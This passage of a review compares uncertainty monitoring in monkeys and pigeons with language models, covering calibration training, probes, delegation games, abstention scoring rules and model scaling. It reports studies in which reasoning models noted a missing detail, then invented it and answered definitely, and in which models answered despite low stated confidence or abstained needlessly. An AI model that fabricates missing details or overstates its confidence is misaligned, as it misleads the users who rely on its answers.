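Lee and Lee repeated RLCR on three models and compared it with their own method, RL-ARC. In RL-ARC, the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If a is its confidence in the answer and r its confidence in the reasoning, the reward is

c − (a − c)² − penalty.

The penalty is a constant times (a − r)² for right answers and another constant times r² for wrong ones. All three models were trained on maths problems and then tested on maths and other subjects, such as trivia and science.

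| Model and training | Maths: accuracy, AUROC, calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy, AUROC, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 41.2%, 0.58, 0.54 | 43.5%, 0.53, 0.49 |
| with RLCR | 54.8%, 0.58, 0.22 | 46.0%, 0.54, 0.20 |
| with RL-ARC | 56.5%, 0.60, 0.18 | 47.3%, 0.54, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 55.6%, 0.51, 0.42 | 51.4%, 0.65, 0.34 |
| with RLCR | 66.0%, 0.76, 0.16 | 51.0%, 0.66, 0.22 |
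| with RL-ARC | 66.1%, 0.83, 0.15 | 51.6%, 0.69, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, before training | 33.2%, 0.61, 0.63 | 46.0%, 0.61, 0.44 |
| with RLCR | 52.1%, 0.80, 0.29 | 42.1%, 0.64, 0.28 |
| with RL-ARC | 56.7%, 0.81, 0.25 | 43.3%, 0.64, 0.19 |

On maths, two of the three models became much better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. On other tasks, calibration error fell sharply in all three, but RLCR raised AUROC, which measures this separation, by only 0.01 to 0.03. So outside maths, the models mainly learned to state lower confidence and got little better at picking out their mistakes.

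RLCR also reduced accuracy more in this study than in the original one. The Llama model answered 59.5% of maths questions correctly when trained for correctness alone and 52.1% when trained with RLCR. RL-ARC recovered more than half of this loss.

RL-ARC's lower calibration error may not come entirely from better self-evaluation, because its penalty encourages the model to understate its confidence. If both constants were 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most by stating 40%. The size of this effect depends on the constants, but any shift towards lower confidence would help on tasks where the model is overconfident. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, but the model still earns the most by stating its confidence accurately.

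### Supervised training of confidence

Researchers can also train confidence without reinforcement learning, by giving a model questions and answers labeled with how often the answers were right. Damani and colleagues recount that Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 this way in 2022, using its measured accuracy as the target for its stated confidence. This resembles P(IK) training, except that the model states the number in words.

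When the right answers are known, supervised training should in principle do as well as reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that directly minimising a proper scoring rule leads to the same optimum, without the random variation from sampling answers.

Damani and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge the answers of the correctness-only model. The second copy's loss for each answer was −c ln f − (1 − c) ln(1 − f), where c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and f is the probability the second copy gave to the answer being right. Training the second copy did not change the first model's answers or accuracy.

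| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC, calibration error | Six other datasets: AUROC, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model's own statement | 0.50, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.46 |
| Separate judge with supervised training | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.58, 0.24 |
| RLCR model's own statement | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.21 |

Supervised training did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, but its AUROC fell more on unfamiliar tasks. Lee and Lee's supervised judges also did much worse outside maths. The Qwen2.5 judge's AUROC was 0.72 on maths, compared with 0.58 for RLCR, but only 0.51 on other tasks. The Qwen3 judge scored 0.83 on maths and 0.57 on other tasks. This may be a limitation of separate judges more than of supervised training, since neither comparison used labelled examples to train the answering model itself to state its confidence.

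Training a model on supervised examples before reinforcement learning can reduce its accuracy on other tasks. Damani and colleagues first trained a maths model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written with the help of DeepSeek-R1, another language model, and then applied RLCR. Its AUROC on maths reached 0.78, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer but then entered an unrelated number. Adding an instruction not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

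### Whether training creates the signal

If a model already contains information about its mistakes before calibration training, the training may only teach it to state that information. Researchers look for such information with probes, simple models that predict something from a language model's internal activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, describes using activations from 3,000 trivia trials to train separate probes to predict whether an answer was right and how confident the model said it was.

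Damani and colleagues rewarded one model only for correctness, without training it to state its confidence. On each training task, a simple measure of this model was still about as informative as the confidence that a model stated after RLCR. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the first model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. On maths, token probabilities were almost useless, at 0.52, but a linear probe reached 0.65, close to RLCR's 0.67.

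Their test of the written analyses supports the same conclusion. They trained judges of three sizes on the outputs of either the correctness-only model or the RLCR model, with the stated confidence removed. The smaller judges did better with the RLCR outputs, but the 7B judges did equally well with both. A capable judge could apparently find the same information in an ordinary solution, so the analyses seem mainly to have made that information easier to use.

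*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had no post-training and was the starting point for RLCR training. Linear probes of its activations accounted for 55% of the variation in its accuracy and 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. However, accuracy and stated confidence corresponded to orthogonal directions in the activations, so a change along one direction has no effect along the other. The model therefore had information about its accuracy that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

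Other models show a similar gap. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe of a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes could detect corrupted steps in a model's working that were not reflected in its stated confidence. The stated confidence seemed to depend mostly on whether the final answer looked plausible.

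But a probe is trained on labelled answers, so, like P(IK), it may only detect which questions are difficult. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a simple version of this concern by trying to predict a model's self-checking and corrections from the words and length of the question and answer. These surface features were weak predictors (AUROC 0.56 to 0.59), but they don't cover everything that can make a question hard.

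Some models may also have little hidden information about their own accuracy for training to expose. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model's activations accounted for much of the variation in two measures of its confidence, but predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.59. The model's calibrated confidence predicted this about as well, with an AUROC of 0.62.

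The strongest sign that training might create a new ability comes from unfamiliar tasks. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA reached an AUROC of 0.68 on the six other datasets, while none of the probes, judges and token probabilities from the correctness-only model exceeded 0.60. RLCR may have given the model a more general way to evaluate its answers, or the information may already have been present and the probes and judges missed it because they had learned cues specific to HotpotQA. The small gains on unfamiliar tasks in Lee and Lee's experiments also make it doubtful that RLCR reliably produces a general ability.

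To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train probes on several tasks before and after RLCR, using the same questions and answers each time. If RLCR mainly teaches the model to report a signal it already has, the probes should perform about equally well before and after, and the model's stated confidence should become about as accurate as the probes' predictions. If RLCR creates a new signal, the probes should improve, including on tasks that neither they nor the model saw in training.

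## Language models that may decline to answer

A model can contain good information about its mistakes, or even state its confidence accurately, and still answer questions it is likely to get wrong. Animal experiments measure whether an animal acts on its uncertainty. Researchers have begun to give AI systems similar tests, in which declining a question or passing it to someone else changes the score.

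### The animal task for artificial agents

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) copy the animal design most directly in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and deep reinforcement learning agents, neural networks that learn from rewards by trial and error. Each system had to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity. It received a reward for a correct choice and a punishment for a wrong one, and it could also decline to choose. As with macaques, they looked at whether the systems declined more often when the stimuli were more alike.

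Voudouris and colleagues report "some limited evidence" that the systems monitor their own uncertainty. They published the study as a one-page abstract without figures, and they don't explain in it whether the evidence is limited because the effect was small, because only some systems showed it, or for another reason.

Even a strong result from the reinforcement learning agents would be hard to interpret, because they learn in much the same way as the simple learner described earlier, which came to decline difficult boxes without monitoring anything. If the agents passed the test, they would strengthen the case of sceptics who doubt that macaques monitor their own uncertainty, since this would show that learning from rewards is enough to pass.

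### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, based two games on animal experiments. In the Delegate Game, a language model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many questions right as possible for the team. Before the game, the model sees a record of 50 earlier questions, which includes its own ungraded answers and shows whether the teammate got each question right.

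Passing a question earns, on average, the teammate's success rate, so that rate is the model's break-even accuracy. If the teammate got 40% of the earlier questions right, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 40%. The game resembles the pigeon experiments in which declining earned a smaller reward. The model has no reason to state its confidence, which makes it harder to succeed by imitating how people write about confidence.

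Ackerman tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on difficult science questions and obscure facts, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model had answered all the questions beforehand, so its earlier result on a question could be used to measure how difficult that question was for it.

A model could do well just by declining questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length and other surface features when calculating how well a model's earlier success predicted its decision to answer. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

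Many models still showed a significant correlation, and newer models generally did better. However, the correlations were weak. The highest for any of the 17 models on any of the four question sets was 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four. If a model got half of the questions right and passed half to its teammate, a correlation of 0.3 would mean, leaving aside the controls, that it passed 65% of the questions it had got wrong and 35% of those it had got right.

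The models' internal signal may partly explain their poor results. Their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75, so even a model that used them perfectly would have passed many of the wrong questions. Ackerman also measured how well the models' decisions followed these probabilities, whether or not the probabilities were a good guide to accuracy, and the best model reached nearly 0.5. Animal researchers can rarely measure the quality of a signal separately from how the animal uses it.

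Some models made poor use of whatever signal they had. Nearly all models passed more questions when their teammate was better, but some were very reluctant to pass any, even when the teammate had a perfect record. OpenAI's models answered too often in 15 of 16 comparisons. This looks like the problem of risk tolerance in animals, although in language models it may come from post-training.

Surface features also misled the models. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted passing were associated with better performance. For example, several models passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those.

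Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones. Most of the other teams did substantially worse than their better member.

### Simpler and stricter versions of the game

In the Delegate Game, the option to pass competes with the possible answers, so response competition might explain some of the results. Ackerman tried a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or pass, then saw the question again if it chose to answer. The models generally still showed the effect, but it was smaller.

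Ackerman also tried a game without a teammate, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and passing earned nothing. This game is closer to the sparse/dense task. The results were broadly similar, but the models' decisions depended more on how hard a question would seem to people in general. The simplest copy of the animal test may therefore be a worse test for language models, because they were trained on a lot of text about what people find difficult.

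The second of the two main games, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, without its earlier answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. In the control condition, it is told that its response was lost in transmission and has to choose again.

Many models changed their answers more often when told the answer was wrong than when told it had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman checked whether the models might be guessing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to their choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did well on both multiple-choice question sets in ways these strategies could not explain.

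The models that did well here were not generally the ones that did well at delegating, so predicting an answer and judging how likely it is to be right seem to be separate abilities. Fujita's capuchin showed a similar separation. He declined tests he was likely to fail but did not seem to know which feature of the sample he remembered.

### When answering pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models may guess because their developers select for guessing, using tests that award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On such a test, a model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so any guess with some chance of success is better than "I don't know". A capuchin with no timeouts and no reward for declining would also get the most food by answering every trial.

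Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers who want a model to rank highly on these benchmarks therefore have good reason to prefer one that guesses.

They suggest telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a wrong answer will cost t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. The average score for answering is then

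p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering (0.8 minus 0.6), while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 (0.7 minus 0.9). Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The same rule applies to a monkey that dislikes a timeout three times as much as it likes a pellet.

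The table shows how much the scoring matters for two hypothetical models that each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains, while the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 60 | 40 |
| 3 points (t = 0.75) | 60 | −20 |

On an ordinary benchmark, the guesser is ahead by 10 points, even though the two models know exactly the same things.

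The same researchers developed the argument in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). As Moon (2026) explains in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the later version of the rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so the threshold for answering is again t. The first version is like the capuchin tests in which errors brought a timeout, and the second is like the pigeon tests in which declining earned a smaller reward.

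### Raising the penalty

A model that follows the rule should abstain more as the penalty rises. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 points. The questions came from school maths, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, or at least 99% sure when the penalty is 100.

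The models hardly changed how often they abstained. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The table gives results for five of them on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores account for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
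|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but don't use it to make good decisions. The clearest example is GPT-5 nano, which usually answered even though its average confidence was 51%, well below the 91% needed to justify answering.

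Poor monitoring also contributed to the problem. The last column is negative for every model, which means that even if the models had followed their stated confidence perfectly, they would have done worse than a model that always abstained. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, but its calibration error was 0.50. A model this overconfident will sometimes answer when it should abstain, even if it applies the rule correctly.

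In other tests, models responded more to the stakes. According to Moon, the four leading models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. However, at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Moon also cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found that large models abstained more at higher thresholds but often departed from the stated value. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, so models can also abstain too often.

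The newest commercial models in these comparisons for which individual scores are given here date from late 2025. More recent models may respond better.

### The wording of the option to abstain

Moon found that the wording of a prompt can affect abstention far more than the stakes do. The main experiment used four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of post-training. The models answered short factual questions under the 2026 version of the rule. Moon added a line to some prompts telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

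| Share of questions on which the model abstained | Rule alone, t = 0.5 | Rule alone, t = 0.9 | With added line, t = 0.5 | With added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 8% | 5% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |

The added line made most models abstain on nearly everything, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed very little. A researcher who tested only the second prompt at a high threshold might conclude that the models were careful about errors.

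Under the rule, a model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline when it needs to be 90% sure, unless its estimate has changed. With the rule alone, the models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one did so on 40%. Stating a threshold might itself change a model's estimate, so these weren't necessarily all failures to apply the rule.

To test whether poor monitoring was the cause, Moon told the models how likely their answers were to be right. For example, a model might read that its answer had a 70% chance of being correct, then have to decide whether to give it under a threshold of 50% or 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where a model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0.

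Most of these small models failed a check similar to one that Sutton and Shettleworth's pigeons passed by choosing sensibly between a certain reward and a gamble whose odds they had learned. The models did somewhat better, averaging 0.18, when the prompt contained only the probabilities and no question. Some seemed to rely on both the figure they were given and their own assessment of the answer, so the check doesn't completely separate monitoring from control.

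Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more strongly to the stated probabilities, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points. They could apply a threshold to a number in the prompt but didn't seem to apply it to their own chances of being right.

### Taking the decision away from the model

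Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding themselves which answers to keep. Moon measured P(True) for each answer, calibrated it using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the calibrated probability was above the threshold. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line.

| Threshold | Model decides: questions answered, accuracy | Researcher decides: questions answered, accuracy |
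|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7%, 82% | 46%, 71% |
| 75% | 9%, 84% | 17%, 82% |
| 90% | 8%, 81% | 4%, 89% |

At a threshold of 50%, the models chose to decline most of the questions, including many they could have answered correctly. P(True) could pick out nearly half of the set, and the models were right on 71% of those questions. At the two higher thresholds, the models' own decisions and P(True) scored nearly the same.

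The conversion can be well calibrated on one set of questions and still lead to bad decisions on another. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 75%, the method answered 29% of the questions and got so many of them wrong that it did worse than abstaining on everything.

### Larger models don't reliably abstain better

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave an early warning about model size in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, explained that larger and more extensively trained models did better on difficult tasks but tended to give plausible wrong answers where other models would have avoided the question. Schellaert doubted that users could make up for this, saying in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial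 intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that people rely too much on models and often miss their mistakes.

A year later, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provided a broader test, with more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. One is about how much of a drug to give a dog, but it leaves out the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. A model could succeed by saying that it didn't know or by pointing out what was missing.

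Size made almost no difference to how well models abstained on average. Among Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the largest was hardly better than the smallest. Models that gave more correct answers weren't consistently better at abstaining either. On questions about recent events, more accurate models tended to abstain less when their information was out of date.

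However, AbstentionBench tests something slightly different from the animal experiments. Nobody could work out the dog's dose without its weight, so a model can recognise the problem from the question alone. A macaque that declines a memory test has to notice that it has forgotten something it might have remembered. A model could be good at spotting when a question lacks information and still be poor at judging which facts it knows, or the reverse.

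Moon's factual questions are closer to the animal tests, and they give mixed evidence on the effect of model size. With the rule alone and a 75% threshold, OLMo 2 7B abstained on 6% of questions and OLMo 2 32B on 36%. The larger model presumably knew more and had less need to abstain, so this looks like better judgement. Of the two, only the 32B model scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, averaging 0.33 points per question with a 3-point penalty for errors. But in the newer OLMo 3 family, a 7B and a 32B model abstained about equally often, on 70% and 67% of questions. Neither 32B model abstained noticeably more when the threshold rose.

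### Training to reason and training to abstain

Post-training can help models abstain, but some kinds make them worse at it. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama, through three stages of post-training. Imitating example responses and learning from people's preferences mostly improved its abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made its abstention worse.

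They found a larger decline in models trained to reason at length before answering. Two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, correctly abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were made from. The decline appeared even in maths and science, where this training had made them more accurate. Giving s1.1 more room to reason generally raised its accuracy further, but either failed to improve its abstention or made it worse.

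The reasoning often expressed doubt. A model might note that a problem lacked a detail, then invent the detail and give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. This looks like monitoring without control, which is easier to observe in models that write out their reasoning than in capuchins, which can't describe theirs.

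Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible, because it favours confident, definite answers. The payoff rule supports this explanation, since a model rewarded only for right answers gets no reward for abstaining, even when it clearly detects a problem. But the main comparison covered only two reasoning models, both from early 2025, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

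Moon tried to train the rule directly into the 7B OLMo 3 model, using examples in which the correct response was to answer or abstain according to the model's recalibrated P(True), at thresholds of 50% and 90%. After training, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold. It should have answered more at a 30% threshold, which it hadn't seen in training, but it answered only 17%. It had apparently learned how to respond to two particular prompts rather than a general rule.

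Training on four thresholds worked better. In a single run, the model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But asking it to reply in a few words made it answer 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. Few psychologists would be convinced that an animal was monitoring its uncertainty if a small change in the display made it stop declining hard trials.

Training may still work despite the results from one small model. The same method did better on a 7B Qwen2.5 model, which scored above zero at a threshold it hadn't trained on. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which, when penalties were high, models trained for one penalty made better decisions than those reached by using an outside threshold. A single model that had to adjust to different penalties responded only weakly.

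Decisions can also improve while calibration gets worse. In all four of Moon's model families, preference training made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by about 9 percentage points on average, with almost no change in accuracy. Yet scores under the abstention rule improved in all four families. Rewards for accurate confidence, like those in RLCR, therefore don't guarantee that a model will abstain at the right times, so researchers need to test its decisions separately.

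## Whether animal failures and model scaling can be compared

Macaques decline the trials they are likely to get wrong, capuchins do so weakly, and pigeons do so in some experiments but not in others. Larger language models are usually better calibrated than smaller ones. These findings alone don't establish that self-knowledge appears in any system, living or artificial, once the system is capable enough, or that capuchins and pigeons are like small models and macaques are like a large one.

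If animal failures were comparable to those of smaller models, we could expect a model that fails today to pass once its developers make it larger. This comparison assumes that species differ mainly in something like size, that failing a test reveals a missing ability, that the tests measure the same thing in animals and models, and that both have similar experience before testing. It also assumes that self-knowledge improves reliably with size in models, but the evidence for that is mixed. Some of the improvement in calibration comes from getting more answers right, and resolution improves with size in some model families but not in others.

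### Species as sizes

Kadavath and colleagues compared four models with the same design and training text, so the models differed in little besides size. A pigeon and a macaque differ in their senses, diet, brain layout and much else.

The closest thing in a brain to a model parameter is probably a synapse, a connection between two neurons, but researchers have counted neurons in many more species. The table gives published estimates for the whole brain and for the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals.

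| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or bird pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 310 million | 72 million |
| Eurasian jay | 1.09 billion | 529 million |
| Tufted capuchin | 3.69 billion | 1.14 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.38 billion | 1.71 billion |

Pigeons, capuchins and macaques do come out in the expected order, but three species would do so by chance one time in six. Ranking them by how closely they are related to humans also gives that order.

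Jays help separate these explanations. They are no more closely related to us than pigeons are, but they have about seven times as many neurons in the pallium. If the number of neurons mattered most, jays should clearly do better than pigeons. Three of seven jays met their experimenters' criterion, but they could see the cups while they decided. Pigeons also declined more of the harder tests when the option to decline appeared together with the test items, so it is uncertain whether jays do better.

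Other animals fit the order less well. Rats have about 200 million neurons, fewer than pigeons, yet they have passed waiting-time tests. Orangutans and gorillas have about 33 billion, five times as many as macaques, but in each experiment only one animal avoided tests when it had to choose in advance. These animals did different tasks, so their results don't refute an effect of size, but whether performance follows size depends heavily on which tests we choose.

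The difference in neuron count between capuchins and macaques is also small compared with the differences in size between language models. A macaque has 1.7 times as many neurons as a capuchin, while the largest model in Kadavath and colleagues' study had 65 times as many parameters as the smallest. Doubling a model's size often does little to improve its resolution. Macaques may not even have more neurons than capuchins. Another count, from two capuchins that differed greatly from each other, averaged about 930 million neurons in each half of the cortex, or about 1.9 billion in total, which is more than the table gives for macaques.

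### Where the neurons are

Brain size is most useful for comparing closely related species. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, cites a meta-analysis in which absolute brain size was the best predictor of cognitive ability among non-human primates. But she notes that the relationship does not hold across orders of mammals. A capybara's brain weighs 75 grams and a capuchin's 52, yet the capuchin has more than twice as many neurons and a much wider range of behaviour.

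According to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), parrots and songbirds typically have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight.

Total neuron counts can also be misleading. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) compared three members of the crow family with pigeons, chickens and ostriches. The ostrich forebrain weighed about three times as much as a crow's. Each half of the ostrich forebrain contained 282 million neurons, compared with more than 350 million in the crows and fewer than 100 million in the pigeons.

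Ostriches are therefore much closer to crows than to pigeons, though they aren't known for being especially intelligent. The crows had about twice as many neurons in two areas that combine information rather than receiving it directly from the senses, and Ströckens and colleagues suggest that these neurons matter most for flexible thinking. If so, ranking species by total neurons counts many cells that have little to do with uncertainty monitoring.

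The bird pallium is also built differently, with clusters of neurons instead of the distinctive layers of the mammalian cortex (*Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*). The *NSF Workshop Report* does describe evidence of layers and columns in the pallium's sensory areas. But a pigeon's brain is still not just a macaque's brain with fewer neurons, which is roughly what the comparison with model sizes requires it to be.

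### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what a subject does on a particular test). Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards objects that an adult names, well before they can say the names. A test that required them to speak would not show what they know.

In this example, speaking is a task demand, a difficulty that the test adds to the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt small models more than large ones. They tested 13 models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and no post-training. For each of four abilities, every model took a less demanding test and a more demanding one.

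| Ability | Less demanding test | More demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer |
| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the intuitive answer | Write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read the word's probability directly | Ask which word comes next, then read its probability |
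| Recognising grammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more grammatical |

In one question of the second kind, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first.

The models usually did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. If size had no effect on the gap, a result at least this strong would arise by chance 0.9% of the time for digit patterns, 4.6% for grammar and 0.5% for word prediction. The gap also shrank for the intuitive wrong answers, but not significantly. In the Pythia models, however, the gap was about the same at every size on three of the four abilities.

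For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, which is stricter than comparing percentages. Suppose a small model scores 60% on the easier test and 40% on the harder one, while a large model scores 95% and 85%. The gap in percentage points halves, from 20 to 10, but the gap in log odds grows from 0.81 to 1.21. Because Hu and Frank used log odds, the shrinking gaps they found for these abilities aren't just a result of large models having little room left to improve.

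The same pattern appeared during training. Hu and Frank tested ten saved versions of one 7B model on digit patterns and word prediction. Both abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests, so a researcher who used only the harder tests would have concluded that they emerged later than they did.

These were base models from 2024 or earlier, and none of the tests measured confidence or abstention. Later work suggests that task demands matter for confidence too, and not only in small models. In Kapikiran and colleagues' 2026 study, GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) scores were no better than chance, but its token probabilities contained a useful signal.

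Demands can also make small models look better than they are, as happened when Tao and colleagues measured confidence from hedging words.

### What task demands mean for capuchins and pigeons

Hu and Frank took the idea from research on children, but they don't claim that a 7B model resembles a young child and a 70B model an adult. Concluding from small models that capuchins have a hidden ability would be an even bigger step. That conclusion needs evidence from capuchins, and there is some. They moved differently after right and wrong answers, even though most of them rarely declined hard trials.

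The tests given to animals require more than uncertainty monitoring. A monkey using the uncertainty response must learn what the icon does, remember this while looking at a box, and choose the icon over two others that often bring food. Other failures have more to do with incentives. Pigeons began to seek information when guessing took more pecks, although the task was no easier to understand. Loconsole and colleagues suggest that context or motivation may explain many earlier failures, and that researchers may need to rethink when uncertainty monitoring evolved.

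But a researcher who blames every failure on the test can never conclude that an ability is missing. Hu and Frank's design avoids this problem by testing a prediction that could be wrong. If task demands are hiding an ability in capuchins, reducing those demands should help capuchins more than macaques. If both species improve equally, or only the macaques improve, task demands don't explain the difference.

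Failing in the same way on several tests with different demands is also stronger evidence than failing on one. Capuchins searched inflexibly in three tests, with samples hidden on a screen, food in tubes and food in cups. Each test had its own difficulties, but these are unlikely to have all produced the same weakness by coincidence.

### Declining and stating a probability

Most evidence on animals comes from choices that have consequences for them, while most evidence on model size comes from the models' probabilities. Both fields have used several kinds of measure, though, and comparing results within a row of this table makes more sense than comparing them across rows.

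| What researchers measure | In animals | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Activity inside the system | Brain recordings | Token probabilities and probes |
| A judgement about an answer already given | Bets, waiting times, movement towards food | P(True) and stated confidence |
| A judgement before the answer | Declining a memory test before the items appear | P(IK) |
| A decision with consequences | The uncertainty response | Abstaining or passing a question to a teammate |

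The last row makes the argument from species to scale much less appealing. Macaques outdo capuchins most clearly in selective declining, but the results from *AbstentionBench* and Moon's experiments suggest that increasing model size has improved this ability least consistently.

We can sometimes convert results from both fields into the same unit, such as the chosen-forced advantage. The strongest correlation in Ackerman's Delegate Game corresponds roughly to a model that answers 65% of the questions it knows and 35% of those it doesn't. If the model knows half of all the questions, its accuracy is 65% on those it chooses to answer and 50% on all of them, an advantage of 15 points.

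Adams and Santi's pigeons had an advantage of 8 points without a delay. This comparison doesn't show that the model monitors uncertainty better than the birds, because the tasks and overall accuracy differed, and the model's result was the best among many models and question sets. Still, the best models' decisions look modest when we score them like an animal's.

### Learning about doubt from text

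Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people hedge, admit ignorance, warn that certain questions are difficult and explain how they know things. Capuchins have nothing like this to learn from.

Information about what people usually know can help a model pass an uncertainty test without monitoring its own uncertainty. A model asked for the middle name of a minor medieval official may decline because people rarely know such things. Ackerman's models may have partly relied on this in the game without a teammate. An animal can take a similar shortcut by avoiding boxes of medium density, but it has to learn from its own results which boxes to avoid.

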